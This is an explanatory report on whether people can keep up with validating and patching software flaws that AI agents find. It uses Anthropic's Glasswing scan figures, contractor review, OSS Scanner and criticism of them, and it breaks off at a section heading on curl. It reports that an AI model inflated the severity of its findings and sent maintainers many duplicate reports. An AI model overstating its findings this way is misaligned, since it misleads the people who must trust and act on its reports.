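# Human capacity to validate and patch vulnerabilities found by AI systems

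## From reported flaw to installed fix: the steps and the people each one needs

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can use to read data, alter it or disable the program. Almost all large programs contain some. Removing them takes researchers who look for flaws, programmers who maintain the code, and administrators and ordinary users who install updates. For a long time, finding the flaws was the scarce skill.

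AI agents built on large language models can read code, run programs and try things out over many steps. By November 2026, such agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention, according to *SoK*, a review of the published evidence (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Public records of vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, but few records include the name of the tool used to find the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. People still decide whether to believe a report, whether a code change goes into the product and when to install it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in May 2026 that verifying, disclosing and patching had become the limiting steps.

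### A bug, a security flaw, a severe flaw

People discussing vulnerability reports often confuse three judgements: whether the program has a bug, whether the bug is a security flaw, and whether the flaw is severe. An invented example shows how these differ. Pixread is a small open-source library (code that anyone may read and reuse) that turns image files into pixels. Three volunteers maintain it. A photo-sharing website uses Pixread to make thumbnails, and a phone maker includes it in a gallery app.

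Suppose Pixread shows some photographs upside down. This is a bug, because the program does not do what its developers intended, but nobody can use it to attack anyone. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

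Suppose a file declares an image 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high. Pixread multiplies the two numbers to calculate how much memory to reserve. The correct answer is 4,295,032,832, but the number format in Pixread's code stops at 4,294,967,295 and starts again from zero, so the result is 65,536. Pixread reserves that many bytes and then writes billions of bytes, overwriting whatever lies next in memory. An attacker who prepares the file carefully may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions. The bug is a security flaw because a stranger can send the file.

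Someone also has to judge how severe the flaw is. Most organisations express severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds these scores to public records, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". NVD analysts score only the innate characteristics of a flaw, so Pixread's overflow gets the same score whether the program runs on a website that accepts files from anyone or on the laptop of a hobbyist who opens only family photographs. A very high score can also reflect missing information, because analysts assume the worst case and assign 10.0 when a vendor publishes no details.

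In a June 2026 directive, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to look beyond a flaw's severity score and prioritize patches by four criteria: whether the affected system is open to outsiders, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to patch a flaw that is in the worst category on all four, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

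These distinctions matter for every statistic about AI findings. A scanner with 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of its reported findings are real, may still find mostly minor flaws.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

An AI agent scans Pixread and flags the multiplication. This is a candidate finding, which nobody has confirmed yet. The person who started the scan may know nothing about memory or image formats. The finding may also be wrong. For example, another function might reject any image wider than 20,000 pixels before the multiplication happens.

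To validate the report, someone builds Pixread, makes a file with the two awkward numbers in it, and checks whether the program writes past the end of its memory. Lbath and colleagues use the term proof of vulnerability for an input or procedure that shows the flaw to be real. Producing one takes knowledge of memory errors and, often, patience to set up the software in the form that people actually use. A tester may confirm a flaw because of a crash that occurs only in a test build nobody ships, or dismiss a real flaw after seeing no crash on a machine with a wider number format.

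The next step is triage, which means sorting findings by validity, severity and urgency. The finder checks whether the flaw affects the current version and whether anyone has already reported it. Pixread's maintainers will repeat much of this work when they receive the report, because they cannot take a stranger's word and they know things the finder does not, such as which of Pixread's functions other programs call. Counting vulnerabilities also takes judgement. A scanner might list the faulty multiplication and the memory overwrite as two findings, but under the CVE rules an overflow that happens only because of another overflow is not counted separately.

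The finder then reports the flaw privately to the project, giving the affected versions, the file and the steps to reproduce the crash. This step requires clear writing more than great technical skill. It can still fail if the project has no security address, nobody reads the mail, or the details leak.

Writing the patch, the code change that removes the flaw, is the job of a maintainer who knows why the code was written the way it was. The obvious patch for Pixread, refusing very large images, would block astronomers who use the library for legitimate ones and would miss a second function that contains the same multiplication. Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct if it removes the root cause without breaking the software, and passing the available tests is not enough to show that. They cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes, all made before the recent wave of AI-written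 patches, failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

To release the fix, the maintainers merge the change, run the tests, publish a new version and tell users that the update matters. Because open-source code is public, anyone watching Pixread's repository can see the change before the new version is ready and work backwards to the flaw. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, considers a public source patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody has marked it as a security fix (Google Project Zero, 2019).

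Deployment, or installing the fix, again requires different people. The website's administrators must notice the new version and test it against their own code. The phone maker must put the new Pixread into the gallery app, release its own update, and wait for phone owners to accept it. Willis (2025) of Project Zero wrote that, for the user, a vulnerability is fixed only once the update is on the device. According to research that Lbath and colleagues cite, a company may take more than six months to install a given client software patch on 90% of its computers.

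### Deadlines, records and rewards

After reporting a flaw privately, the finder keeps it secret for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that the maintainers can release a fix before the details become public. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is called an embargo. If the flaw is fixed on time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. It can allow up to 14 extra days if a vendor commits to releasing a fix shortly after the deadline. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

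The team adopted deadlines because its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Of the 1,927 flaws that fell under the rule with the grace period, vendors had fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period by July 2025, and Project Zero had published the other 60 without a patch. The rule is still in force, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

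This arrangement depends on two assumptions, one of which is that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed) each year, or roughly 1.4% over 90 days. That estimate dates from a time when discoveries were rarer. Rediscovery should become more common when many people use similar AI systems to search the same code. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

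The other premise is that turning a published report into a working attack takes a lot of effort. Project Zero relies on this premise when it argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws gives attackers little help. The premise looks weaker now that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, has used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours.

Publication usually brings a CVE record, an entry with a standard identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises several kinds of organisation to issue identifiers, including vendors, open-source foundations and research groups. The one with the closest connection to the product, often its vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier, and it must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. The rules recommend assigning an identifier whether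 or not a fix exists, so the number of CVE records doesn't show how many flaws have been fixed. The records also omit some flaws. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, cite a large study of open-source software in which a substantial fraction of real fixes never received an identifier or any public notice.

Some organisations also run bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for valid findings, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Human analysts check the submissions, assess their impact and throw out duplicates. According to Ding and colleagues, analysts used to save time by treating a well-written report as a sign of careful work. Language models write well whether or not the flaw exists, so analysts now have to reconstruct the argument of a polished report to refute it. Bounties encourage people to send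 in weak reports on the chance that one pays, which is why the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended that project's bounty in January 2026.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

How much of this work a team can do in a week follows from three numbers:

capacity = people × hours per person ÷ hours per report

weekly growth of the backlog = arrivals − capacity

Pixread's three maintainers each have 10 hours a week for security reports, and a report takes 5 hours on average from first reading to released fix, so together they can handle 6 reports a week. If 15 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 9 a week and reaches 81 after nine weeks. A report added to the end of that queue waits more than 13 weeks before anyone opens it, by which time a 90-day deadline has passed.

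The maintainers could halve the time they spend on each report, for instance with better tools, or someone could filter out false reports before they arrive. Suppose that 9 of the 15 reports are false.

| Change | Reports handled a week | Reports arriving a week | Weekly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 15 | +9 |
| Time per report halved to 2.5 hours | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| 9 false reports filtered out by others | 6 | 6 | 0 |
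| Both | 12 | 6 | −6 |

Halving the time only slows the backlog's growth. Filtering alone stops the growth but doesn't reduce the existing backlog. Doing both would clear a backlog of 90 in 15 weeks.

However, the filtering row overstates how much filtering helps. If the maintainers do the filtering themselves and spend half an hour on each report, that takes 7.5 of their 30 hours. They can then handle only 4.5 of the 6 real reports that arrive each week, and the backlog grows again. The row also assumes that a false report takes as much work as a real one. If a false report takes 2 hours to reject and a real one takes 9.5 hours to fix, the average over all 15 is still 5 hours, but the 6 real reports need 57 hours a week, so even perfect filtering would leave the team with little more than half the time it needs.

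When different people do each step, the slowest step limits the output of the whole process. If an outside firm validates 20 findings a week for Pixread, but the maintainers can write only 4 patches and a release manager can ship 10, the project produces 4 fixes a week. Doubling the firm's staff would only lengthen the queue for patches. In a small project, the same people do everything, so every step draws on the same hours. If validation takes 1.5 of the 5 hours each report needs and an AI system does all of it, capacity rises from 6 to about 8.6 reports a week, still well short of 15.

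The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, aimed until 2026 to analyse every CVE record and add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026) reports that its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not reduce a backlog dating from early 2024. In April 2026 it limited its analysis to records that meet priority criteria, stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the issuer has given one, and moved the old backlog to a category named "Not Scheduled".

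Ordinary software projects are often in the same condition. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) estimated how quickly work arrived and was completed, using 2,000 issues from Apache, a large family of open-source projects, and 2,000 bugs in the core of Mozilla's software. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all of the Mozilla bugs entered queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking queues. Most of this was general development work that did not come from AI scanners, and the public trackers do not separate waiting time from working time. Still, the results suggest that many projects already had no spare capacity.

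Handling the most severe issues first shortens their wait but makes everything else wait longer. When Stucke replayed Apache's records in that order, critical issues spent an estimated 227 fewer days in the queues, with no extra work done overall. Reserving part of the staff's time for critical issues has a similar effect, but the size of the reserve matters a great deal, because issues arrive irregularly and a team that is busy nearly all the time cannot catch up after a bad week. In Stucke's model of Apache, the average delay is 640 days when critical work fills 90% of the reserved time, 137.5 days at 70%, and 46.7 days at 50%. These figures are calculations, since nobody has tried this at Apache.

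Adding up everyone's hours can mislead too, since the people with time to spare may not know the code. Stucke counted two projects as able to help each other if enough of the same people had resolved issues in both. At Qt, which makes tools for building user interfaces, projects that set aside a quarter of their own capacity could cover 12.8% of critical issues alone and 98.1% if they could also borrow capacity from other projects. At the database maker MariaDB, the share stayed at 14.2% even with borrowing, because the possible helpers had no spare capacity either. Three quarters of Apache's projects had no eligible helper.

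### A model of AI-accelerated discovery

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, builds the same arithmetic into a mathematical model of a company with many connected computer systems. Each system holds a pool of undiscovered flaws, U, which new code keeps refilling. Before AI, people discover flaws at a rate λ for each flaw in the pool, and AI multiplies that rate by a factor k. A fraction θ of the discoveries is worth acting on and joins a queue, from which staff can remove at most μ flaws in each period. The backlog stays stable only while

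θ × k × λ × U < μ

A company that received 4 worthwhile findings a week before AI and can fix 6 will therefore fall behind once k passes 1.5. Working through old flaws can cause a temporary surge in findings. New flaws keep being added, however, which sets a lasting minimum rate of findings, and in the long run the company's capacity to fix them has to exceed that rate.

Overload then makes triage worse. Faghani defines load, L, as the number of findings that arrive divided by the number staff can sort properly. When L is above 1, the quality of triage is 1 ÷ (1 + γ(L − 1)), where γ represents how badly staff cope with overload. With 15 arrivals, capacity for 6 and γ at 1, quality drops to 0.4. The formula for exposure divides by this quality, so the same open flaws produce two and a half times as much exposure, on the assumption that dangerous flaws are now waiting behind trivial ones.

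Attackers also get faster. In the model, a flaw is dangerous from the day a reliable exploit exists until the day of the fix. If the fix takes 60 days and the exploit takes 45, the company is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts exploit development by two-thirds, to 15 days, the exposure triples to 45 days even though the defenders are no slower. Open flaws also help an intruder move from one system to the next. Above a certain combination of backlog and connectedness, break-ins spread faster than staff can contain them.

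Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps, with k from 1 to 10. Backlog and damage rose with k. The paper's abstract recommends separating systems from one another (segmentation) as potentially more effective than faster fixing in networks that depend on a few hubs. But in the simulation of such a network at k = 8, doubling the capacity to fix lowered the risk measure to 0.66, while weakening the connections by 60% left it at 0.83. Doing both lowered it to 0.62.

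These results come from a model, not from measurements. Faghani chose the parameters, calibrated none of them on a real company, and describes the results as qualitative. Some assumptions also bias the outcome. The equations count only known flaws as dangerous, so a flaw is harmless until the defenders' own scan finds it. Real attackers search for flaws themselves, so this assumption makes discovery look worse than it is. Another assumption makes discovery look better than it is. The model drops findings that are not worth acting on before it calculates the triage load, so false reports take up no staff time, contrary to the experience of Pixread's maintainers.

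Public records do not yet show the slowdown or the faster attacks that the model describes. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' reports to vendors, and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it was based on only 28 cases. For flaws that CISA lists as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median gap between record and listing has stayed at 2 to 5 days since 2022. However, the fix times cover only reports that vendors fixed, so the medians leave out those still in a backlog.

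## Anthropic's open-source scans and the contract firms that check them

Since late 2025, Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. It publishes a dashboard of the backlog, showing how many findings have reached each step toward a fix. On 2 November 2026, the dashboard listed 37,966 candidate findings, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

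Much of this work belongs to Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations initially used Claude Mythos Preview to examine their own software, while Anthropic scanned open-source projects that many others depend on. The dashboard covers only the open-source scans. Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

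### From a scan to a report

Anthropic's scanning software maps a project's code, starts several AI agents that look for flaws, sorts what they find and drafts reports. Every distinct crash or suspected flaw becomes a candidate. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "candidate" to include untested hypotheses, so some of the 37,966 candidates will turn out to be wrong.

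Six outside security research firms check candidate vulnerabilities under contract. A researcher at one of the firms reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is a real bug and reassesses its severity. If the bug is real, someone looks for an existing fix and then writes a detailed report to the maintainers. Anthropic's own staff do this work in a small number of cases. As findings grew in number, Anthropic first brought in outsiders to help validate them and write patches, and it says it set up the process to keep false positives low. Its disclosure policy also commits it to pacing reports to what maintainers can handle.

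One early finding was a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

Some maintainers ask for everything the model has found, and Anthropic sends them the findings directly, bypassing the contract firms, with a warning that they may include false positives. Anthropic calls both these reports and the ones the firms have checked "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, explained to a security mailing list that "disclosed" here means maintainers have received a report, and the public may still not know about the flaw.

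Anthropic also keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic adds a status and severity ratings when the report goes out, and names the project only when the disclosure window closes.

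Little is public about how the firms work. Anthropic lists them on its website, but the dashboard shows only their combined results, not their staff numbers or hours. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found in April that some CVE records for Anthropic's discoveries credited Calif.io, an independent research firm. The firms work for Anthropic and judge each report before any maintainer sees it.

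The best-documented part of the firms' work is their check of the model's severity ratings. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. By November the comparison covered 1,868 findings, and exact agreement was 88.0%. Most of the disagreements were over the critical rating, the most severe. Claude rated 302 findings critical, but the firms agreed on only 170 and lowered most of the others to high.

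The November comparison leaves out findings that aren't on the ledger, which probably include many that the firms rated as minor. The May figures cover every reviewed finding that the model had rated high or critical, and they show much less agreement.

### The count in May 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reported on scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The six firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

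Nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but 493 of the real ones were less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic multiplied the 6,202 existing candidates by 62.4% to estimate that they would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity were waiting for a report. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches:

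- Many of the reports were recent and still within the 90-day disclosure period, so more patches were likely to follow.
- Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to search for the fix with Claude, and it probably misses some.
- Maintainers had too much to do. Several told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

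Later figures weaken the argument about the 90-day period. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports of all severities by 22 May, so by 2 November maintainers had held them for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for these reports, 967 would still have had no known fix. Some of the 967 may have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, but the end of the disclosure period clearly did not bring enough patches to clear the queue.

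Anthropic also wrote that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. Like the Zero Day Initiative's median fix times, this average covers only the flaws already fixed, which were about one in seven in May.

Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source patching largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

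### From May to November

The table compares the dashboard's counts on the two dates. They cover all severities.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
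| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reports counted in May went to 281 projects, and those counted in November went to 680. Over the 164 days between the two counts, the models added about 91 candidate vulnerabilities a day. The firms reviewed 27 a day, maintainers received 21 reports a day, and the number of known patches grew by 3 a day.

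Anthropic describes human triage and review as the rate-limiting step. Review does limit how many reports Anthropic can send, since the firms would have needed to work more than three times as fast to keep up with the model. But maintainers were already receiving about seven reports for every patch they released, so adding reviewers alone would mostly lengthen the queue for patches, as in the Pixread example.

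Maintainers have also become less likely to answer, and reports now reach far more projects than in May. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% in November, which left 1,452 reports without any recorded response. They may have read some of these without replying, and Anthropic counts a patch even when the maintainers never wrote back.

The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after their review. Some of the other 4,147 were flaws that someone had already reported, and Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs have not reached maintainers because of "capacity limitations". The dashboard does not show how many belong to each group. Hiring firms to validate findings has therefore moved part of the backlog to the reporting step, where someone has to prepare the report and contact a maintainer who has time for it.

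### Do reports get fixed more often after a firm's review?

A breakdown of the 629 patches by route shows a large difference. Maintainers had fixed 464 of 1,871 reports that a firm had reviewed, or 24.8%, and 165 of 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly, or 5.1%. (These group sizes differ by nine reports from those on the dashboard, which is too few to affect the comparison.)

Review could plausibly make a fix more likely, though not necessarily almost five times as likely. A firm's report gives a maintainer some assurance that the flaw is real, describes how to reproduce it and may include a tested patch. Maintainers who trust a report can skip part of their own checking.

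However, the two groups differed in severity from the start, because the program prioritizes critical and high findings when it sends reports through the firms. In May, about three quarters of the firm-reviewed reports were rated high or critical, compared with 15% of the direct ones. Maintainers fix severe flaws first, and by then they had patched 14% of the high or critical reports (75 of 530) but only 2% of the others (22 of 1,066).

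If review by a firm had no effect and only severity mattered, then based on those fix rates and the mix of severities in each group, maintainers would have fixed roughly 11% of the firm-reviewed reports and 4% of the direct ones by May, a ratio of nearly three to one. Severity alone could therefore explain a good part of the gap. How much is unclear, because most of the severe reports had also gone through a firm, so the 14% fix rate may already include some benefit from review.

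Other differences affect the comparison in both directions. Direct reports include false positives, which lower their fix rate because there is nothing to patch. Maintainers who get a large bundle at once will also leave some of it for later. But projects that ask for everything probably have more time for security work than most, which should raise the rate for direct reports. Report age doesn't seem to explain the gap, since a larger share of the direct reports than of the reviewed ones dated from before 22 May.

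To measure the effect of review, Anthropic would have to take findings of similar severity from the same projects and randomly choose which ones a firm checks first. Without such a trial, the figures show that severe, carefully checked reports get fixed more often, but not how much of this is due to the checking.

### How long the open reports would take to clear

Known patches rose from 97 to 629 in 164 days, which is 532 patches, or about 3.2 a day. On 2 November, 4,458 reports had no known patch. At the same pace,

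4,458 open reports ÷ 3.24 patches a day ≈ 1,374 days

or almost four years. This is an illustration of scale, and several things would shorten it.

Some open reports need no patch. They may duplicate another report, describe something the maintainers consider harmless, or be wrong. Maintainers have also made fixes that Anthropic does not know about. If, for illustration, a fifth of the open reports need no work and maintainers have made 50% more fixes since May than Anthropic has noticed, about 3,300 reports would remain. At the resulting pace of 4.9 patches a day, clearing them would take a little under two years. Projects could also speed up, for instance if they gained paid staff or better tools.

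The calculation leaves out new reports, which affect the result more than all the corrections do. Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day over the same period. If reports kept arriving at that rate, the queue would grow by about 18 a day and never clear. Maintainers are also likely to fix the easy and urgent flaws first, so later fixes may take longer.

The pace of patching has shown no clear change so far. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity reviewed it on 8 September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and another 208 followed by 2 November. That is 3 to 4 patches a day, depending on when Anthropic compiled the September figure, compared with about 3 a day before then.

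The danger from a four-year queue also depends on which flaws are left in it. If maintainers fix the critical flaws within weeks and leave hundreds of minor ones open, the total will look bad even though users are fairly safe. Visitors can filter the dashboard by severity, but its headline total counts a flaw that lets someone forge a bank's certificate the same as one that causes a rare crash.

### OSS Scanner: reports that no human has checked

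On 8 October 2026, Anthropic offered to send maintainers findings that people had not yet reviewed, because it still had too few reviewers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers had also begun to ask for the raw findings, and Anthropic had already sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports.

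The new service, OSS Scanner, turns these requests into a standing arrangement. It is modeled on Google's OSS-Fuzz, which automatically tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. A project's core maintainer applies with a contact address and instructions for building the software. Anthropic then scans the code periodically for free and emails the maintainer a bundle of reports. Each report explains a suspected flaw and includes a way to reproduce it. Where possible, it also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and proposes a patch. AI agents double-check the findings without human review.

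*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want. These instructions address a weakness of the earlier reports, which often relied on the model's guesses about a project's own rules.

No disclosure deadline applies to an unchecked report. If Anthropic later validates the finding through its ordinary process, a 90-day disclosure period can begin when it notifies the maintainers. Projects may pause the reports or leave the service. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agreement requires maintainers to check every report and proposed patch themselves and to keep each report confidential until they have fixed the flaw. The agreement warns that a proposed patch may be incomplete or break the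 software, and it caps Anthropic's liability at $1,000.

Penetration testers, who look for ways to break into systems, examined 97 high and critical findings for Anthropic. The findings came from an early version and covered 48 projects. The testers judged that 85 met the standard for an ordinary report. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The result is impressive, but the testers were working for Anthropic, and the sample contained no medium or low findings, which Cornelißen argues cause much of the routine work in triage.

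Maintainers who received early reports were mostly positive. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption library secures much of the internet, said the reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. An engineer could verify a report right away when it came with a working exploit. At wolfSSL, Todd Ouska counted 74 reports, of which 72 were valid but only five became published vulnerabilities (CVEs).

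Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says that the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified high and critical reports. The restriction is sensible because a batch of unchecked findings would set a team that is already behind even further back, but it also limits how much the service can reduce the backlog. Cornelißen objects that the fast route helps those who need it least, while a library maintained by two people in their evenings has to wait until someone at Anthropic or one of the firms has time. By 10 October, nine projects had joined, including Bitcoin Core and the package manager Homebrew.

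Cornelißen also worries about reports getting lost. With no deadline, a real flaw can sit in a pile of unread reports without the software's users knowing. This problem is hard to avoid, because a deadline would be unfair to maintainers who receive dozens of unverified findings at once. The service gets information to maintainers sooner and lets teams with spare time use it, but the total human work changes little, except where the reports are good enough to check quickly.

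### VulnCheck's criticism

The most widely reported criticism of the program came a month later, when the researcher Patrick Garrity argued in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 of the 37,966 findings had led to fixes, just 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figures in the trade press and noted that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the debate, but its figures come from Anthropic's public records, so others can check them.

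The ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", while the dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen concluded that the 217 are part of the 629, and the ledger's totals support this. On 2 November it had 4,866 entries marked "disclosed" and 217 marked "fixed", a total of 5,083, which is almost the same as the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. About 400 patched flaws must therefore still be marked "disclosed", so not all of the 4,866 are unfixed.

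Anthropic's policy of waiting around 45 days after an early patch to reveal a finding may explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because the dashboard already showed 421 patches on 8 September, 55 days before the November update, so far more than 217 should have been ready to appear as fixed. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202, and he also found inconsistencies between Anthropic's lists of advisories. His complaint about poor record-keeping is valid, but his claim that only 15 more flaws were fixed in two months is not, because the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period.

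The choice of denominator also matters. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but maintainers never received most of those candidates, so they could not have fixed them. Dividing the 629 patches by the 5,087 reports gives 12.4%, which is about twenty times higher, though seven in eight reports still had no known fix.

Garrity asked how the true positive rate could have risen from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November when the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. His objection is partly right. Anthropic calculates the rate by dividing the findings that the firms consider real by all the findings they have reviewed. It counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainers will not fix as real, so duplicates of genuine bugs do not lower the rate.

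Most of the duplicates were probably never part of the calculation. When Anthropic marked them in November, its counts of direct reports, total reports and acknowledgements all fell. Anthropic explains that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. The company cited nearly 5,000 unchecked reports in early October, and the November dashboard showed 3,225. The difference is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger. If these are largely the same reports, about a third of the reports sent directly to maintainers repeated another Anthropic finding.

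Duplicates are a more serious problem for maintainers than for the true positive rate, because someone has to read two reports before noticing that they describe one flaw. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic found the same bug twice, so the jump in duplicates doesn't confirm, as Garrity thought, that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. His September review is better evidence for that, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

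A finding may have been withdrawn because Anthropic retracted it, because Anthropic discovered that it matched a known issue, or because someone edited its details, which created a new hash and a new entry. The 419 withdrawals therefore can't be treated as a count of false positives, and they don't rule out mistakes by the firms. Anthropic warns that a reviewer may have marked a finding as real in error, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

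The larger limitation of the 94.2% rate is that it covers only the candidates the firms have reviewed, which are about 17% of the total and were not chosen at random by Anthropic. It gives no direct evidence about the other 31,590. It also measures whether a contractor judges a bug to be real, which is a lower standard than a maintainer's decision that the bug is a vulnerability worth an urgent fix.

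Garrity has the stronger case on severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic accepts that some maintainers have found its ratings inflated, and explains that projects have their own severity rules, which the model cannot access when it scans. The explanation is reasonable, but maintainers still have to re-rate the findings, and a team that sorts its work by the model's ratings will give too much of it top priority.

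Two other criticisms, that Anthropic's CVEs are few and that attackers rarely exploit them, carry less weight. VulnCheck attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The number of CVEs will lag well behind the number of discoveries because most of Anthropic's reports have no known patch and remain confidential. One would also hope for few attacks when defenders find flaws first, although the low number may equally mean that many of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

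VulnCheck's final objection is that OSS Scanner moves the work of validation to maintainers, which it does by design. Participation is voluntary, and some participating teams clearly value the reports, but the reports still need a good deal of judgement. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities in their first bundle and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

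## curl: what AI reports ask of one small project

The maintainers who sorted those 45 claims look after curl, a free program for moving data over the internet, for example to download a file or send a form to a website. Few people run curl by hand, and most use it without knowing, through software that contains its library, libcurl, in phone apps, cars, televisions, printers and medical devices. Stenberg, who has led the project for almost thirty years, estimates that libcurl has about thirty billion installations, though the number can shift by billions when one popular app adopts or drops it.

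No company or foundation owns the project. Stenberg worked on curl in his spare time until 2019 and has since worked on it full time, funded by sponsors, donors and customers who buy support. In November 2026 he thanked eight long-serving core maintainers. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he calls the security team "small and lean". These few people do almost every job in the Pixread example. They also assign the CVE identifiers, because curl is authorised to assign its own.

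### Reports of flaws that did not exist

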